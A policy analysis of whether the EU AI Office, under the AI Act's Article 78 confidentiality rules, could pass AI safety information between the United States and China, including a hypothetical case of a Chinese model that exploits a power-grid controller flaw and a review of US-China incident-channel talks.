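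American courts treat foreign companies similarly. In 1987, the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale argued before the US Supreme Court that French law barred it from giving evidence to the victims of a crash in Iowa. The Court held that American judges could still order disclosure, though they should take foreign interests into account. The US government would therefore find it awkward to argue that one country's secrecy rules should always override another's investigation.

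Political pressure is a larger obstacle than American secrecy law. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation under Section 301, an American law that can lead to tariffs. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The Commission risks similar reactions if it opens the formal proceedings it reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic.

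American pressure could also weaken the Commission's position with Chinese companies. If the Commission backed away from penalizing OpenAI or Anthropic and then fined Moonshot for a comparable failure, the Chinese Ministry of Justice would have a much better case for calling European AI enforcement discriminatory and ordering Moonshot not to cooperate.

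## Passing what Europe learns to Washington and Beijing

A developer's answer goes into a European Commission file. European law limits who else may read the file, so the Commission cannot share most of what American or Chinese safety officials would want from it.

### What Article 78 lets officials share

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the confidentiality rules for the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. They can ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. An archive of Chinese safety tests, kept in case Washington asks for it, would be hard to defend under these rules.

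Recital 167 explains that these duties exist so that EU and national authorities can trust one another. Article 78(5) separately allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators in a non-EU country where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection.

No such arrangement on AI with the United States or China appears to be public. The closest is with Singapore. EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety* describes an arrangement, signed by the Commission and Singapore's digital ministry, for the AI Office to work with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. That could matter for Chinese developers, since MiniMax and Z.ai both list Singapore companies as their providers. But an agreement to cooperate does not necessarily guarantee confidentiality, so even Singapore may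 not qualify.

The term "regulatory authorities" also complicates sharing with Washington, because CAISI, the American agency that would find a test report on a Chinese model most useful, tests models but does not regulate anyone. The AI Office might have to sign an agreement with a different American agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which has less expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities. China has an obvious regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, but few European officials would want to argue in court that it adequately protects American trade secrets.

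A company can also agree to let officials share its information. In merger reviews, companies often sign waivers that let the Commission and American authorities discuss the same confidential documents, because they want both to approve the deal quickly. A Chinese AI developer would have no comparable reason to let Brussels talk to Washington about its models, except perhaps to clear itself of an accusation.

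Confidential documents can reach a competitor's advisers without a waiver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for AI Act cases, lets a company that receives preliminary findings against it ask to see the file. The European Commission must normally show all the documents, without redactions, to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the company, and can hold back a document only in exceptional circumstances. These advisers cannot be the company's employees, cannot pass the documents on, and can use them only for that case and related AI Act cases. If the Commission issued preliminary findings against OpenAI and had a Moonshot test report on the same file, OpenAI's outside experts could in principle read the report.

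Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes Article 78 for not separating public disclosure, which can help competitors copy a product, from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which is much less risky. The distinction is useful, although Article 78 governs what officials do with information and gives a developer no right to withhold it from them. Disclosure to a foreign regulator falls somewhere between the two in risk, because the developer must trust a government it did not choose to deal with.

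### What can travel

Officials can still share a good deal without any agreement.

| Message | Can the AI Office send it now? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes | Some tests for dangerous skills are themselves risky to publish |
| Training summaries and published decisions | Yes, and anyone can read them already | They contain little about safety |
| Europe's own tests of downloaded weights | Probably | Washington and Beijing can run the same tests |
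| Findings combined across several developers | Yes, if nobody can recognize a company | Few Chinese companies are in the group |
| Types of incident, without names | Yes | Readers may recognize a famous case |
| A named developer's test results, training records or source code | Not without its consent or a confidentiality arrangement | These are what the other government would want most |

The published decisions are more useful than they look. The Garante and AGCM both summarized DeepSeek's answers in them, so American and Chinese officials can read the summaries in Italian. AGCM's summary of how DeepSeek reduces hallucinations has probably reached more people than any confidential memo on the subject would have.

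Combining several developers' answers can still reveal individual results. About ten companies received the AI Office's safety questions in August 2026, and the Commission has not said how many were Chinese. Suppose two were, and the AI Office reported that their models completed an average of 12 steps in a simulated attack. A company that knew its own model had completed 9 steps would know that the other's had completed 15. Averaging all ten companies' results would hide both, but Washington would then learn almost nothing about China from the figure.

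Test methods are the easiest thing to share, and European officials already share them with the United States. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes how members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The network had run earlier exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The members were as interested in the methods as in the scores, because small changes in test design could change the results significantly.

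The United States is a member of the network and China is not, so Washington can get European test methods directly, while Beijing has to rely on what the members publish. If Europe wanted to share something useful with China, a testing method would be a sensible choice, because it contains no company's secrets, and Chinese and European testers could run it on the same downloaded model and compare scores.

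*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on how the AI Office could work with the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends regular communication about risk monitoring and incident reports, and separate work where confidentiality or different priorities require it. If two friendly European institutions need to keep some of their work separate, the AI Office and a Chinese ministry would need to keep much more of theirs separate.

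### A dangerous capability in a Chinese model

To test these rules, suppose a Chinese developer sells Europeans access to a closed model with systemic risk. The AI Office requests information, and the developer sends it an internal test report. In the test, the model, working as an agent, found and exploited an unknown flaw in a controller that power companies use in Europe, the United States and China.

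The AI Office would first want to confirm the result. Under the July 2026 procedure, the Commission can ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers tried. Outside experts it brings in take on the same duty of confidentiality. The Commission can also share the result with national authorities in the EU, since Article 78 does not stop European authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

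The AI Office would help most by calling the company that makes the controller. The flaw is a defect in that company's product, so the Office could probably report it without revealing the developer's secrets or even naming the model. The manufacturer could then send a fix to its customers in Europe, the United States and China, which would make power stations in Texas and Guangdong safer without any government having to pass a message to another.

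The model could still find another flaw, so the AI Office would also have to deal with the developer. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A public order would alert Washington and Beijing, whatever the Commission left out of it.

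The AI Office could not send Washington the test report, but it could tell CAISI that a model on the European market had found a flaw of this kind, and describe the test in general terms. CAISI could then buy access to the likely models and test them itself. It would soon find the right one, because few closed Chinese models are on sale in Europe. The Commission's lawyers might therefore object even to the anonymous warning.

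If the developer had published the weights, the AI Office would have less information to protect. CAISI could download the model and run the same test, and the AI Office could publish its own results to help CAISI decide what to test.

China's government counts as a foreign government under Article 78 even though the developer is Chinese, so the AI Office would need the developer's consent to give Chinese officials the report. The developer could also send it to them itself. European officials might still hesitate to share it, because instructions for breaking into power stations would be useful to the Chinese and American militaries, and Article 78 requires officials to protect public security as well as trade secrets. The AI Office could reasonably warn both governments of the danger without explaining how the attack works.

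In this example, the AI Office had a report only because the model carried systemic risk. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, points out that the Act deals with biological weapons and deliberately harmful autonomous AI only through its general duties for models with systemic risk.

### What developers would do if their answers traveled

Suppose the developer expected its report to reach Washington. It could send the full report, or it could send a vague one and risk a fine. Leaving other considerations aside, it does better by sending the full report only if

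p × L < q × F

where p is the chance that the report reaches the American government, L is what that would cost the developer, q is the chance that the AI Office catches a misleading answer, and F is the fine.

A developer with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of at most €30 million. If the AI Office would catch one misleading answer in five, the expected fine is €6 million. If the developer also thinks that American officials would use the report to justify cutting off its chips or customers, at a cost of €300 million, a 2% chance of the report reaching Washington would cancel out the expected fine. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out lost European sales and any instructions from Beijing. But halving the chance of a leak would encourage honesty as much as doubling the fine, and the Commission cannot raise fines above the legal maximum.

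Without lying, a cautious developer could answer each question as narrowly as possible, write less down, or keep the model out of Europe. It could also run fewer tests so that it had fewer results to hand over, which would be the worst outcome for safety. The Act leaves developers some choice about which tests to run. Chinese developers already publish few results. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year.

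American companies would react much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their services in China on security grounds. Neither would willingly describe its best model's hacking skills to an office it expected to share the description with Beijing.

A developer might sometimes want the AI Office to share its answers with other governments. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and a developer that had not done so could show the AI Office its data records and consent to a one-sentence public finding. The AI Office would keep the records confidential. This is probably the most attractive service Europe could offer a Chinese company. But the records might not support the developer, and if it then withheld consent, Washington would suspect it of distillation. Developers with something to hide would not volunteer, and those with a few awkward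 datasets might not either.

### The argument for Europe as a broker

Published arguments for a larger European role support parts of the case for Europe carrying information between the United States and China, but they tend to stop short of proposing it. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), by a speaker at a technology fair in Tianjin, treats EU-China cooperation as settled and discusses only where and how it would work best. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and the Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting closer ties with Europe.

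European officials mostly talk about global agreements. After the American access cut in June 2026, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called powerful AI models a "shared global challenge", Xinhua reported. That autumn she pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU also backs a call, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

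Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) welcomes that call as a sign that middle powers, countries with influence but no leading AI industry, are building the means to coordinate. It counts 20 countries and the EU among the signatories, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, while Uuk counts 20 countries besides Finland and Norway. The UK did not sign. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can keep some control over their technology only by acting together. Both are arguments for giving middle powers a say of their own, which is different from having them carry messages for the two great powers.

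The best case for Europe as a broker is that its AI Office can verify some things and has the same powers over American and Chinese developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected AI commitments with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If the AI Office announced that a Chinese developer and an American one had both run the tests they claimed to have run, each government would have better evidence than the other's word.

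The AI Office can check only what the Act covers. Elcano notes that military uses fall outside it, and many experimental models never reach the European market. American and Chinese officials worry about both. A European finding could reassure them about commercial models but would leave them uncertain about the rest.

### A regulator as go-between

Unlike most brokers, the AI Office can fine both sides. The more useful a developer's answer is, the more likely it is to contain evidence of a breach. *Looking ahead* notes that the AI Office is a regulator, while the UK's institute works with companies' proprietary information without being one. A developer can tell the UK's institute about a failed safeguard without worrying that the institute will fine it.

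Defenders of the idea can reply that the power to punish makes companies' answers more reliable. A voluntary partner can leave out bad news, while a company that misleads the AI Office takes a legal risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects countries that don't want inspectors, and governments still rely on its findings. But the United States and China sit on that agency's board and agreed to its rules, whereas neither has any say over the AI Office, which answers to the European Commission.

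The Commission could give the job to a separate team, perhaps the evaluation capacity it plans for 2027, and promise not to use the team's findings in enforcement. That would make companies more open, but officials could hardly promise to do nothing if they learned that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Europe also has disputes with both Washington and Beijing. Before trade talks in October 2026, the French president and German chancellor wrote to the Commission's president that China's "systemic market-distorting practices" threatened Europe's industrial base, according to the Global Times' *EU trade chief visits Beijing for second round of China-EU trade talks*. The Chinese state newspaper complains that the EU has revised its cybersecurity and procurement laws to shut out Chinese companies. The EU has also largely excluded Chinese organizations from some key areas of its main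 research program for 2026 and 2027.

Besides tariff threats, Europe faces limits on its access to American models. ENISA now has Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Exame's *Anthropic libera acesso ao Mythos para agência europeia* (2026) reported that, according to the Commission's spokesman, the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's institute did not get the new version either. If the AI Office had to compare the best American and Chinese models for the two governments, it might be comparing an older American model with a new Chinese one.

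Europe's disputes with both Washington and Beijing might make it look more balanced than an ally of either. Trade talks also show that governments can negotiate while they are in dispute. The danger is that AI safety becomes something to trade. A Chinese official could offer access to a developer's records in return for lower tariffs on electric cars, and a European trade minister might be tempted to accept.

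### Europe's own talks with China

The EU would need a working relationship with Beijing on AI before it could pass anything on, and the two have done little to build one. In September 2023, the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová and China's vice-premier Zhang Guoqing led the second round of a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing, which covered AI, data rules, online platforms and product safety (Commission account in Press Club Brussels, *Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue*). No third round appears to have followed.

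More recent contacts between the EU and China have focused on other topics. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a summit and a strategic dialogue between the two foreign policy chiefs in July 2025. In June 2026, trade ministers set up regular consultations with four working groups, on trade and investment balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization, according to The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*. The export controls group may discuss AI, but as a product to control.

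When the ministers met again in Beijing on October 8 and 9, they discussed tariffs, hybrid cars, rare earths and animal diseases. The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026) mentions no discussion of AI. The two sides agreed to warn each other before adding companies to their export control lists. A similar early warning about dangerous models would be a modest start, and ministers could add it to the agenda of their next meeting in March 2027.

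The most direct exchange on AI safety was between people who cannot commit either government. In September 2026, the EU's and China's economic and social councils, which bring together employers, unions and civil society groups to advise officials, held a round table in Hangzhou. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese employers' representative, as saying that no country could manage AI's risks alone or keep them out by closing its borders. Miao Wei, a member of a Chinese political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks and joint action against crimes that use AI. The report mentions no developers at the meeting, although DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

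European governments also disagree about China. *Fragmented Europe* (2026), by researchers from 22 countries in the European Think-tank Network on China, describes a general shift toward reducing dependence on Chinese technology and wide differences between governments on the details. France wants sovereignty in AI, which limits its cooperation with both China and the United States. German scientists argue about the "risks of not engaging" with China, while security officials want more caution. Austria presents itself as a small neutral country and avoids both warm relations and a break with China. The report's chapter on Hungary describes a preference for engagement.

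These differences matter less for the AI Act than for most China policy, because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. It does not need permission from Germany or Hungary to question Moonshot. A confidentiality agreement with Beijing would be much more political, and a member government that distrusted China could campaign against it.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

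The American and Chinese governments have made much faster progress with each other than Europe has with China. The table leaves out US-China trade meetings, where AI was not the main subject.

| Date | EU and China | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | First official talks on AI, in Geneva |
| July 2025 | Summit and strategic dialogue | No official AI talks during a two-year break |
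| May 2026 | | Presidents agree in Beijing to start new AI safety talks |
| June 2026 | New trade consultations, with no group on AI | |
| September 2026 | Economic and social councils discuss AI | Presidents agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| October 2026 | Trade ministers meet again | |
| November 2026 | | Presidents meet in Shenzhen and pledge more cooperation on AI |

The September agreement took shape in meetings between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, Trump and Xi approved a channel for such incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

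The topics of the US-China talks overlap heavily with what Europe would offer. Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. Test methods are the easiest thing for Europe to share with Beijing, and the United States was planning to share its own.

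Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western researchers have also met directly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to agree on warnings and proposals for their governments.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials think direct talks could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, Washington has less need for a European go-between. Such remarks would also make Chinese officials more suspicious of safety questions from anyone. According to the Korea Times, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

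Direct talks between Washington and Beijing still have little substance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent did say they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision by AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Stephen Wu, an investor, said the incident channel still needed a definition of an "incident" and a decision about who would sit at each end.

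Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents were bad enough to tell the other side about, and hire technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

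Europe is ahead on the first of these requirements because the AI Act already makes developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents. American and Chinese officials could borrow the Act's definitions without giving Europe a part in the channel. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, so the two governments will face the problem that Article 78 tries to solve.

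A European channel would be most valuable if the direct channel between Washington and Beijing broke down, as it did for two years after Geneva. Companies would still have the same legal duties to the AI Office, but a serious enough quarrel would probably affect Europe too, since either government could tell its companies to stop cooperating.

### Nobody has asked Europe

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked Europe to pass messages. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a Brussels Times analysis of the September summit, concluded that the rest of the world, Europe included, was "not part of the conversation".

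China has its own preferred forums. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. In July 2026, China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that gives it a bigger part in writing the rules than any European process would. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen he opposes any global AI rules.

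People who want a neutral setting for US-China talks do not necessarily want a European go-between. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in the China newsletter Sinocism, calls for American and Chinese officials to meet every three months in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The host would provide the venue, Bessent and He would talk directly, and technical groups would continue the work between meetings.

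Supporters of a European role can answer that Europe would need an invitation only to hand over confidential material, not to collect information or publish test methods. It could share non-confidential material at the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, drew representatives of more than 170 countries, and the Commission's Roberto Viola spoke for the EU and its member states, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). A meeting of that size is unsuitable for sharing a developer's test report, but European officials could present a definition of a serious incident or a test for hacking skills. Chinese officials, who have no seat in the network of safety institutes, could then try it on their own models.
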